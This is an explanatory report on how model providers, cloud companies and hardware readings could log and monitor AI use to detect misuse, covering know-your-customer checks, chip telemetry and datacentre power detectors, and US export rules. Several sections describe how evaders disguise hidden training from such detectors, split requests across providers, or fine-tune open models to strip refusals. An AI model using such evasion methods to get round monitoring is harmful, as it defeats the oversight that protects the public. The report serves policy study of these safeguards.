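# Monitoring and logging AI use in data centres to detect misuse

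## How AI use leaves records in a data centre

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, using large amounts of data. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. When someone uses a strong model, whether for homework or to plan a crime, inference usually happens in a data centre owned by a large company. The companies that handle the request can observe it and record parts of it. Some researchers propose using such records to detect people who use AI models to cause harm, and a law could make the record-keeping compulsory. Whether this could work depends first on who holds which information.

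### The path of a request

Suppose a student uses a small software company's study app to ask how vaccines train the immune system. The app's server receives the question along with what the company knows about the student, such as a username, an internet address and perhaps a payment card. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for companies that build on its models, advises them to make users register and log in.

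The small company has no model of its own, so its server adds instructions ("answer at school level") and the earlier conversation, then sends everything through an application programming interface (API) to a model provider, the company that serves the model. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law journal article, describes an API as a mechanism through which two pieces of software exchange requests and responses. An API can check who is calling and can be the only way to reach the model, which makes it a natural place to keep records.

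The request includes a key, a secret string that identifies the app company's account, but it need not include anything about the student. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that apps attach a "safety identifier", a scrambled version of the username that stays the same across requests. Without it, the model provider may read the whole question and know only which company sent it. OpenAI also warns customers of certain models that if they don't send per-user identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access because of suspicious cybersecurity traffic. Some apps send their requests through a gateway, an intermediary service such as Vercel's, which can pass the identifier along.

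The model provider's software splits text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes and produces. The provider can read the prompt (what goes in) and the output (what comes back), and it counts the tokens in both. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. All four count tokens for every request, with separate counts for the "reasoning" tokens that some models produce before they answer. The companies bill by these counts, so the counts exist even when no one is looking for misuse.

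The model often runs on someone else's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and published privacy policies to describe what these companies, called compute providers, can see. A compute provider knows who its customer is, which hardware the customer rents and for how many hours, how much power the machines draw and how much data moves between them. Some providers also track how busy each chip is. By design, they typically cannot inspect the customer's code or data. In this example the customer is the model provider, so the student and the app company do not appear in the compute provider's records.

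A request is finally processed on an accelerator, a chip specialised for AI arithmetic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the chip receives only a stream of very low-level instructions, with no label showing that a request is about vaccines, for example. The chip's electricity use does reveal what type of work it is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers put a current probe on a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran seventeen language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) distinguished between training, inference and non-AI computation with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. An outsider can take such measurements without the chip operator's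 cooperation. However, the categories are coarse, so the method can show that a chip is answering requests but cannot recover their content.

The answer then travels back by the same route, and every company that could read the question can read the answer.

Which company holds a customer's prompts and outputs can depend on where the customer bought access to the model. On Bedrock, AWS's service for calling models from many developers, AWS runs its own copy of each model in accounts that the developer cannot enter. Developers therefore have no access to the prompts and outputs, according to AWS's *Data protection*. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its two successors, AWS keeps this text for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS may review the text during that time because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, but Anthropic receives none of it.

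An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools such as a web browser. It leaves a longer record because one instruction from a user can set off hundreds of calls to the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines a full activity log as one that holds the prompts, the web pages and other material that the model received, its reasoning and planned actions, its outputs, and the inputs and outputs of the software around it. Some of that software may run on the app company's machines, in which case the model provider's log is incomplete.

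### Logging, monitoring, retention and reporting

Records of AI use contain two kinds of information. Content is the text of prompts and outputs, and metadata is everything else about a request, such as the account, the time and the number of tokens. A UK government guide, Defra's *Amazon Bedrock*, describes a system that separates them. One AWS log records the user's identity, the time and the internet address of each call, and another can optionally record content.

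The student's question about vaccines and a question about altering a virus to defeat them could have the same length, arrive at the same hour and cost the same, so metadata would not tell them apart. Metadata is better at showing patterns, such as ten thousand requests overnight from a new account or fifty accounts that share one payment card.

People also tend to run together four activities that a company can carry out separately:

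- **Logging** is writing down content or metadata so that someone can examine it later.
- **Monitoring** is examining use for signs of misuse, either as it happens or from logs.
- **Retention** is keeping a log for some period, the retention window, before deleting it.
- **Reporting** is passing information to an outside body such as the police or a regulator.

OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. Such a program could block a request without anyone keeping a copy, which would be monitoring without logging. A company can also log everything and leave the logs unread until it receives a court order. Under zero data retention, a contract term that OpenAI offers to eligible customers, the company does not keep prompts and responses after processing a request, though Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*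 notes an exception. Heim and Fist's group draw a similar distinction for compute providers between record keeping, which is only collection, and verification, which means actively checking what a customer does. They think that in many cases a provider should hold its records internally and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant.

A law could require any one of the four without the others. Someone might object to company staff reading conversations but accept an automatic check that keeps no record. Another person might accept a 30-day log but object to routine reports to the police.

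### Why a few companies handle so much inference

Strong models are too big for ordinary computers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least eight of them, connected closely enough to exchange intermediate results for every token. It is also cheaper to share the chips among many users. To produce a token, the chips must read parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many users' requests at the same time. A machine that serves one person wastes most of that capacity and sits idle when that person isn't using it. According to *AI Governance Day*, a 2024 report from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, inference for models in high demand takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres.

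Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That figure covers all AI computing, including training, and owning the chips does not necessarily mean being able to read the prompts. The leading developers use a smaller share. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used 10 to 15% of working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half. The rest includes computing for social media recommendation systems, smaller developers and open-weight models.

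Who can read an AI conversation depends on who runs the model, so the five companies that own the hardware behind most AI computing do not necessarily see most AI conversations. Only the developer of a closed model and the hosts it chooses have the model's parameters, so unless someone steals them, every use passes through one of those companies. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. If a customer runs such a model on rented chips, the compute provider does not normally see the text, just as it does not normally see the text OpenAI processes on chips it rents. Someone who runs a smaller model at home does not use a compute provider at all.

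| | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model on chips the user rents | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of prompts and outputs | App company, and the model provider or cloud host | The user | The user |
| Account and payment details | App company, model provider or cloud host | Compute provider | Nobody |
| Token counts | Model provider or cloud host | The user's own software | The user's own software |
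| Power draw and network traffic | Compute provider | Compute provider | Electricity and internet companies, for the household as a whole |

Many people use open-weight models in a fourth way, through a company that hosts the model and sells access to it. That company can read the text just as the provider of a closed model can.

### Where the proposal came from

The simplest version of the proposal is that companies that run AI models for others, or rent out the machines they run on, should keep records of use, check them for serious misuse and act on what they find.

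Monitoring AI use in data centres grew out of work on governing AI through computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government ensure that compute providers check who their customers are, as banks do. A few months later, Sastry and Heim's group made the general case for governing AI through computing power. They argued that data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to track, whereas AI chips are physical objects that can be counted, located and withheld, and very few companies make them.

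Sastry and colleagues were mainly concerned with training. They expected it to be very difficult to find every deployment of a given model, because a single copy needs relatively little computing power, and they gave this as a reason to regulate development too. They also warned that naive monitoring of what customers compute could be "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights. Heim and colleagues gave compute providers four roles: securing systems, keeping records, verifying and enforcing. They did not cover services that offer ready-made models, where a company can read the prompts, but remarked that the same ideas might help if anyone wanted to regulate those services.

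Attention has since moved toward use, partly because developers found that a model can do more if it spends more computation on each answer, by reasoning for longer or making repeated attempts. The size of the training run is then a weaker guide to what the model can do. Ansari complains that compute governance so far "is a governance of training" and lists twenty mechanisms that could apply to inference, fifteen of which Ansari finds have a technical basis in commercial products today. This assessment assumes a cooperative company and a user of low or medium skill; Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state that runs the model itself. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* goes further and suggests requiring all inference to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging, perhaps without collecting personal data.

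Privacy concerns are harder to answer when monitoring AI use than when monitoring training. Heim and Fist's group could respond that their training scheme concerned a limited number of corporations, whose data the law protects less strictly than that of individuals. That response does not apply to a log of what millions of individuals typed.

### What would have to be true

Misuse here means a person deliberately using a model to cause serious harm: to break into computer systems, get help with a biological weapon, defraud people or plan violence. It excludes accidents and models that misbehave without being told to. *Small models, big threats* (2026) also includes disinformation among the dangers, though disinformation is much harder to distinguish from lawful speech.

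These harms leave traces of very different sizes. An agent that probes a company's network may make thousands of calls, and a fraudster may reuse one script on hundreds of victims. A conversation about a pathogen or a planned shooting may take only a few hundred words. Monitoring for unusual volume therefore has some chance of detecting the network probing and the fraud, but almost no chance of detecting the conversations.

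For the proposal to work, all of the following must hold:

1. Someone on the path of the request can observe information that separates misuse from ordinary use.
2. That information leads to a real person or organisation, and not to a stolen card.
3. The relevant part of it gets written down and still exists when someone needs it.
4. Software or staff can pick out misuse from a mass of innocent requests without accusing too many innocent people.
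5. Somebody acts on the finding soon enough to matter.
6. The law allows all this, and requires it of companies that would not do it unasked.
7. The records stay out of reach of people who would abuse them, inside the company and in government as well as outside.
8. Enough harmful use passes through the places where anyone keeps records.

Failures along this chain compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of harmful use passes through a place with records, and that each of the first five conditions holds for 80% of the cases that remain at that point. The scheme would then stop 0.8⁶ of harmful use, or about 26%. That might still be well worth having for the worst harms, and the prospect of being caught would also deter some people. The seventh condition is left out of this calculation because, if it fails, the scheme can do more harm than good even when it catches everyone it should.

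## Choosing where to observe: the model provider, the cloud company or the hardware

Someone designing a scheme to detect misuse must first choose whether to observe the model provider, the compute provider, or the electricity that a chip or a whole building uses. Each step away from the text of requests intrudes less on privacy, but the first step, from the model provider to the compute provider, loses almost all the information about what a request was for.

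### The model provider

Only a company that runs the model can tell a question about how vaccines work from one about how to defeat them. It can also compare a question with earlier ones from the same account, and it can refuse to answer. Ansari points out that a cloud company hosting other developers' models can impose its own checks on all the traffic it carries, whatever the developers do. Google's Vertex AI, for example, screens the images that customers send to Anthropic's Claude for child sexual abuse material.

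Monitoring intrudes most on privacy here, because a program has to examine everyone's requests to find the rare harmful one, and people ask AI models about their illnesses, divorces and employers. Ansari thinks a legal regime for monitoring individual requests would resemble communications surveillance more than financial reporting. Ansari also considers it unresolved whether current privacy laws allow monitoring in the detail that enforcement would need.

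A model provider sees only its own traffic, so if someone splits a problem between two companies' models, each company has an incomplete record.

### Four roles for the compute provider

Governments already use private companies as intermediaries. Airlines check passengers' identities, phone companies keep records of customers' activity, and banks look for money laundering. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers, which are one step further from the text than model providers, could do similar work for AI. There are few large compute providers, and each typically serves several AI companies, so a regulator would have fewer firms to deal with.

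Compute providers acting as securers would protect models and data from theft. Theft matters for misuse because a thief can run a stolen model where nobody keeps logs. Heim and colleagues think good standard precautions stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

As record keepers, cloud companies would store high-level information about who rented which machines and for how long. Policymakers could use these records to see where computing power is going, and investigators could use them after an incident to work out who was responsible. Heim and colleagues rate this role "highly feasible" because providers already collect such records for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention.

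Heim and colleagues think that cloud companies, acting as verifiers, could probably confirm a large customer's identity, tell what type of work its machines are doing and estimate how much computing it uses. The companies cannot currently find out which model a customer runs, or on what data, without looking at the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

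As enforcers, cloud companies would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. They can easily close an account, or take milder steps such as stopping one job or reducing the customer's share of the machines during an investigation. To block a particular model wherever customers run it, they would have to look inside customers' work.

By these ratings, a compute provider can close the account of someone who is using a model to write ransomware, but it cannot discover the misuse from its own records. It would have to hear about it from the police or a victim. Heim and colleagues separate verification from enforcement partly so that a provider can act on intelligence it did not gather itself.

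The gap matters less for their purpose, which was to enforce rules on the few companies that train the largest models. Their case study was US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until the government rescinded it in January 2025.

### What billing and usage data show

Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers and read the privacy policies of several to find out what these companies already know. The table is based on their findings.

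| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Data on groups of machines | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, but the work probably runs less efficiently |
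| Data on single machines | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, but the work probably runs less efficiently |
| The work itself | Code, training data, prompts | No | Providers cannot normally inspect it |

Billing data alone can separate the largest training runs from most other work, because a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips joined by a very fast network is much more likely than others to be training a large model. Usage data make the distinction clearer. During a training run, the chips are almost constantly busy. The machines exchange data with each other in regular patterns but exchange little with the internet, whereas a service that answers the public's questions exchanges data with the internet all day.

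A provider could write these rules by hand or train a classifier on past examples. Researchers trained one on an MIT collection of more than 3,000 jobs, and it told apart ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn against expecting the same accuracy in a real data centre, because the people who built such datasets mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggest that customers declare what they are doing and that providers use the classifier to check the declarations, then look more closely at unclear cases.

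To estimate the size of a job, a provider can multiply four numbers:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × share of the peak actually used

Suppose a customer rents 64 chips for 30 days, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the customer uses 30% of that capacity. The chips would perform about 5 × 10²² operations in total. A language model needs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters could process about 250 billion tokens in the month.

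Such an estimate is useful for judging scale. Heim and colleagues note that, for inference, the amount of computing reflects how many copies of a model are running and how fast. It could show that a customer has enough capacity to send fraudulent messages to millions of people. But a 2,000-token conversation about a pathogen would be one part in 125 million of the month's work, too small a share for any estimate of this kind to detect.

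Customers can also split their work among several providers so that none sees the whole. Heim and colleagues compare this to breaking up a bank deposit to stay below a reporting threshold. They think it would be difficult for the largest training runs, because a developer would need more than ten providers with enough connected chips. Inference is much easier to split because each request is independent, so a customer can spread requests over small accounts at many companies and lose little.

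An AI developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, would be verifying itself. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections or whistleblower protections in such cases.

### Hosted models and bare machines

A cloud company handles every prompt to the models it hosts, but it cannot see the text when a customer rents machines instead. How much else it can measure depends on what it rents out. Customers usually get a virtual machine, which is a share of a physical computer that the company manages with its own software. That software can record how busy the hardware is. With "bare metal", the customer gets the whole computer and is responsible for all the software on it. The company still controls the network and can measure power and traffic from outside.

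A customer who does not want anyone to read their prompts can move from a hosted model to a rented machine. This takes some technical skill, and the customer must pay for chips that sit idle between requests and use a model that may be weaker than the best closed ones. A fraud ring could manage that. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to counter this by letting cloud providers read their customers' code and data. They hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove specific facts about their work without exposing the rest.

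### Readings from the chip

Nvidia's chips continuously report on their own condition. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether such readings are enough to catch someone who disguises model training as other work. It used nine counters, read once a second, that cover things like temperature, power draw, memory use and the flow of data in and out. The counters contain no text, code or parameters, and reading them does not measurably slow the chip.

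The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of chip. The jobs were training, inference, or other work such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency. Their classifier used thirty-second stretches of readings to separate training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest.

They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier on them. One disguise mixed training with twenty times as much inference. Others imitated cryptocurrency mining or added idle time. To see how the classifier would handle unforeseen disguises, they removed each family of disguises from its training data in turn and tested it on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2%, excluding the last round.

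In that round, the evader had a copy of the classifier and could, for example, train only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. Accuracy against unseen attacks of this type ranged from 43% to 87%.

Training is hard to hide because it needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same number of tokens. Both run a forward pass through the model, but training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

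A 3% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when training is rare. If 1,000 customers run inference and 10 secretly train, one round of checks would flag about 30 innocent customers along with the 10 that are training. A provider could demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but would then miss more of the training.

Whether the readings can be trusted also depends on who controls the machine. The owner of a data centre can forge them, though a customer who does not control the operating system cannot easily do so. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold only if tamper-resistant hardware protects the counters. A provider would probably need similar protection on bare machines, where the customer runs the operating system.

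### Readings from the building's power supply

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) avoids forged readings by using a meter that the operator does not control, attached where power enters the facility. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Inference lacks this shared rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

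The rhythm of a real run drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down, which defeats a test for one fixed frequency. The researchers therefore adapted a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency around once a second. It then searches for a path from frame to frame that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around. The score of a path is

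V = (total strength along the path − total frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

Strength here is the logarithm of the power at a frequency relative to the frame's median. One step is a sixteenth of a hertz. The detector reports training if the best path scores above a threshold.

In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of five-minute windows in which an operator was training openly. It gave false alarms in 1% of windows where inference had replaced the large training run. A fixed-frequency test fell from 98% to 59% when the rhythm drifted by a tenth of a hertz. A simple meter is enough, because the detector needs only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. By comparison, the probe in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* took ten million readings a second right beside the chip.

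Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways an operator could hide a training run. Only one made detection much harder, which was to vary the amount of work in each training step so widely that the regular rhythm disappeared. The most effective version hid 73% of five-minute windows, but a test that combined a day's 288 windows still caught 87% of these disguised runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In an experiment with a very small language model, the disguised run also needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

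These numbers are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large facility. All their power traces came from a simulation, and they built the inference part of it themselves without checking it against real traces. A battery between the chips and the meter could hide the rhythm, although a second meter between the battery and the chips would detect it. Some innocent work also has a rhythm, so a company testing its models on a large batch of questions could set off the alarm without training anything.

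### Why physical readings cannot pick out a harmful prompt

Even if both detectors worked perfectly, they would be little help in detecting most misuse, because they only distinguish training from other computing. They would classify both vaccine questions as other computing.

A finer power sensor would probably not help, because the chip reads the same parameters and does the same kinds of multiplication to answer either question. The two questions differ in the numbers the chip multiplies, but its power draw depends mostly on how many multiplications it performs and how fast. A meter at the building's entrance also combines the power used to answer thousands of people's requests.

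One type of misuse does involve training. Someone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) until it stops refusing harmful requests. Chip readings might expose this on a rented machine, but the worst result Rahman and Tajdari report, below 50% detection, was for a disguised form of light fine-tuning. Kimpson and colleagues treat small fine-tuning jobs as part of the background. Even if they detected fine-tuning, neither method could distinguish training that removes a model's refusals from training on a company's customer service manual.

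Physical readings are the least intrusive option for users, but companies may still object. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier work in which magnetic readings from a chip's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network the chip was running, and a developer may regard that structure as a trade secret.

### Monitoring content and monitoring patterns

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Position* that testing a model before release is no longer enough. Users can make a released model more capable by giving it more computing power per answer, building better software around it or supplying data that its developer never had. The researchers call these improvements "non-model gains". One response they consider is monitoring in the cloud, and they distinguish between monitoring content and monitoring patterns of computation.

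Content monitoring examines text. For customers who call a hosted model, one possibility is an automated system that keeps and inspects a log only when a very precise check points to a specific type of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. For customers who rent hardware, it might have to wait for advances in confidential computing. Even then, it is doubtful that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

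Pattern monitoring looks for unusual amounts of inference. This could work for tasks that attract criminals and benefit from a lot of computing, such as searching software for security holes. Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether such tasks use, and will continue to use, enough computing to stand out to a cloud provider.

A search for security holes may not be misuse, because defenders look for them too. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent built for this purpose, found a previously unknown security hole in 2024, and other groups have built similar systems. An attacker and a defender who run the same search produce much the same pattern of use. Heavy use also becomes a weaker warning sign as more ordinary businesses leave agents running for hours.

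The paper suggests that the two methods are most promising in combination. If a classifier detects possibly dangerous content just as an account's computing use jumps, that might justify inspecting particular logs, unless the activity fits the legitimate purposes of a customer whose identity the provider has verified.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the content check wrongly flags one innocent account in 1,000, the pattern check wrongly flags one in 100, and the errors are independent. Both checks would then flag only one innocent account in 100,000, so far fewer people would have their conversations read. The errors would not be independent for a security company, though, because its ordinary work would trigger both checks, so the exception for verified customers is essential.

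A worse drawback of requiring both signals is that the test would miss a short conversation about a pathogen, which causes no jump in computing. The combination suits detecting hacking, but to catch dangerous advice, a provider has to be willing to act on content alone.

### How ready the tools are

Ansari's survey of twenty mechanisms gives a rough idea of which tools exist. Six are for monitoring, seven are for verifying that reports about a system are true, and seven are for enforcement. Ansari rates the readiness of each on a four-point scale:

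1. Currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology in production.
2. Near-term: the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration.
3. Requires research and development: key parts are missing, and the work may take five to ten years.
4. Speculative: the mechanism exists only as an academic idea.

The six monitoring mechanisms are as follows.

| What the mechanism records | Readiness |
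|---|---|
| Tokens used by each request | Currently deployable |
| Which parts of the model each request activates | Near-term |
| Reasoning tokens and reused computation, counted separately | Currently deployable |
| Which region's data centres served the request | Currently deployable |
| Which account made the request, with a traceable log | Currently deployable |
| Energy use and cost of each request | Speculative |

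The near-term entry refers to models that use only some of their parameters, called experts, for each token. A log of the active experts could show, for example, whether a customer mostly writes code or looks up facts. These models generate this information internally, but none of the companies Ansari studied offers it to customers.

None of the six mechanisms consists of reading text for signs of misuse. Ansari classes output filters as enforcement and inspection of a model's written reasoning as verification. A government that required only the "monitoring" part of the list would get good records of who used AI and how much, but would still need other tools to find out what they used it for.

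"Currently deployable" is also a modest standard, which a token counter built for billing can meet. Ansari rated each tool against twelve adversaries to judge whether it would work against someone who resists it. The adversaries were a developer, a company that deploys a model, a user and a person who fine-tunes a model, each at three levels of capability.

Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with little skill or money, six against a user of medium capability, and three against a user with the resources of a state. When a state deploys the model itself, seventeen are inadequate and the other three give only partial protection: hardware that certifies which software ran, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on the rate of requests.

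Almost all the tools depend on an honest company to operate them, and a state with its own data centre can leave them out. Even the partial rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari reasons that a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale, but a state with enough chips would not.

The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Nobody rechecked the ratings of how well the mechanisms hold up against adversaries. The evidence about products comes from the companies' own documents as of May 2026, which Ansari searched by keyword and did not read in full. For AWS, Ansari searched a user guide of about 4,800 pages.

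I would not lean on the difference between thirteen adequate mechanisms and eleven.

The result for states depends less on who does the rating, because a government that runs a downloaded model on its own chips leaves no records with any company.

### Which vantage point suits which threat

Dangerous advice, such as help with a pathogen or a planned shooting, can be detected only from the text of the conversation, so the only useful place to observe it is the company that runs the model. If a society finds it unacceptable for software to examine everyone's prompts, it has to give up detecting this type of misuse from records of AI use.

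The model provider is also the right place to observe hacking and large-scale fraud through a hosted model. But monitoring for these can intrude less on users' privacy, because the provider can use metadata to narrow the search and then read the text of far fewer accounts.

If the same criminals run an open-weight model on rented chips, the compute provider becomes the best available observer. It is unlikely to notice the crime by itself, but if investigators trace an attack to one of its internet addresses, it can look up who was renting the machine and close the account. This requires reliable customer details and billing records, which providers largely have already, but not access to prompts or outputs.

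Chip readings and power meters are best suited to finding large training runs that are hidden or undeclared. They could support a rule that limits who may train powerful models, or an agreement between countries that do not trust each other's reports. A power meter is the only one of these tools that might work on a state's own data centre, and only if the state agrees to have it installed. It could then indicate that the state was training a model, but not what the state used its models for.

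## Tying requests to a customer

If a log shows that someone asked a model for help breaking into a retailer's network, the provider can refuse to continue and close the account. It can do little more unless it knows who the person is. The same person can open another account an hour later with a new email address, and the provider can't tell the police who they are. The log may still help the provider improve its classifiers.

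### Levels of identification

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) reports what cloud companies told the US Commerce Department about the data they collect before opening an account. There was no standard set, but companies normally required an email address and a payment card. An email address is free and a card may be stolen, though a shared card can still link accounts.

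A provider can also verify an organisation by checking that the company exists and confirming who runs it. This establishes who is responsible for the account, but not which employee sent a request.

A government ID ties an account to a person, but providers need not ask every customer for proof of identity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can require it when its systems detect signs of trouble, such as resale of access or use from a country it does not serve. It bans accounts that fail the check.

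The most demanding level is a vetted-access programme, in which the provider also asks what the customer does and why they need a sensitive capability. A virologist with a valid passport may still have bad intentions, and the text of expert research often does not reveal them. Anthropic reached this conclusion after finding researchers using Claude to work on toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons. Its classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic now thinks trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

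### Know-your-customer checks for compute providers

Banks call their identity checks know-your-customer (KYC). Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers run similar checks, but only on customers who buy enough computing to train a frontier model. They suggested initially setting the threshold at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models in 2023, and reviewing it regularly. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of models at the time.

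A compute provider would add up the chip hours it already bills for. Warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold would give it time to complete the checks, and it would cut off a customer who reached the threshold without passing them. Its duties might include the following:

- Identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control, and check these details against government registries.
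- Ask in general terms what the computing is for, and watch for use that doesn't fit the answer.
- Report customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government, for example because they are on a sanctions list or the source of their money is unclear.
- Keep records of whom it served and whom it refused.

Egan and Heim expected some customers to hide behind shell companies or divide their purchases among providers. They suggested that providers compare customer lists with a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which reveals only the entries the lists have in common. Competition law might still restrict such sharing.

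The scheme is plausible because a customer spending tens of millions of dollars usually negotiates with a sales team and already has ownership documents to show a bank. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to be far above or far below the threshold, so its exact position would matter for few of them.

### The 2024 proposal and what became of it

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, proposed a rule with two main duties. The duties came from different presidents and had different outcomes.

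The first came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 to combat foreign cyberattacks. US companies that rent out computing would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers, whether or not those customers worked on AI. They would also have to ensure that foreign resellers did the same, because attackers could rent machines through a reseller that didn't keep track of identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security could exempt a company that had a good programme for deterring abuse. It could also restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in a country where many attacks originated.

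The other duty, from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, would have required US providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Lu writes that the report would include the fact of the training run and the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. Lu objects that the draft made the duty depend on what a model could do without explaining how to determine that. A provider might have had to look into a customer's data to find out.

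Companies had already raised doubts when the department consulted them in 2021. Some thought malicious hackers were savvy enough to get around identity checks, and others thought the restrictions would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies.

When the Biden order ended in January 2025, the training reports lost their basis, and the identity checks did not become binding. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2026, states that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers. It gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used restricted Nvidia chips through AWS. This became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

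By then, Washington's main concern was China's access to computing power. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces a gap in the export controls to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that they did not cover computing provided over a network. The bureau confirmed this in 2014, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent one in another country.

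The US government first tried to tie remote chip use to known customers through conditions on chip sales. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), a buyer of certain advanced chips in China must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching them remotely. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must also identify intended remote users in certain countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

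A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Under its main test, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres with these customers must identify their end users.

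"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. That is enough to run about 95 copies of a trillion-parameter model, at eight chips each. The rule may slow a Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model abroad, but it does not affect a French fraudster who rents eight chips or buys access to Claude.

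Congress is considering two bills. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would extend export controls to computing that customers use through the cloud. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes this reporting as voluntary.

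### Why these checks fit small accounts badly

Egan and Heim explicitly left inference out of their scheme, and their design would be hard to extend to it. To illustrate with invented numbers, a thorough check that costs $500 in staff time would equal 0.001% of the cost of a $50 million training run, but more than two years' revenue from a customer who pays $20 a month. A provider with millions of small customers would have to automate the check, and would then make many mistakes.

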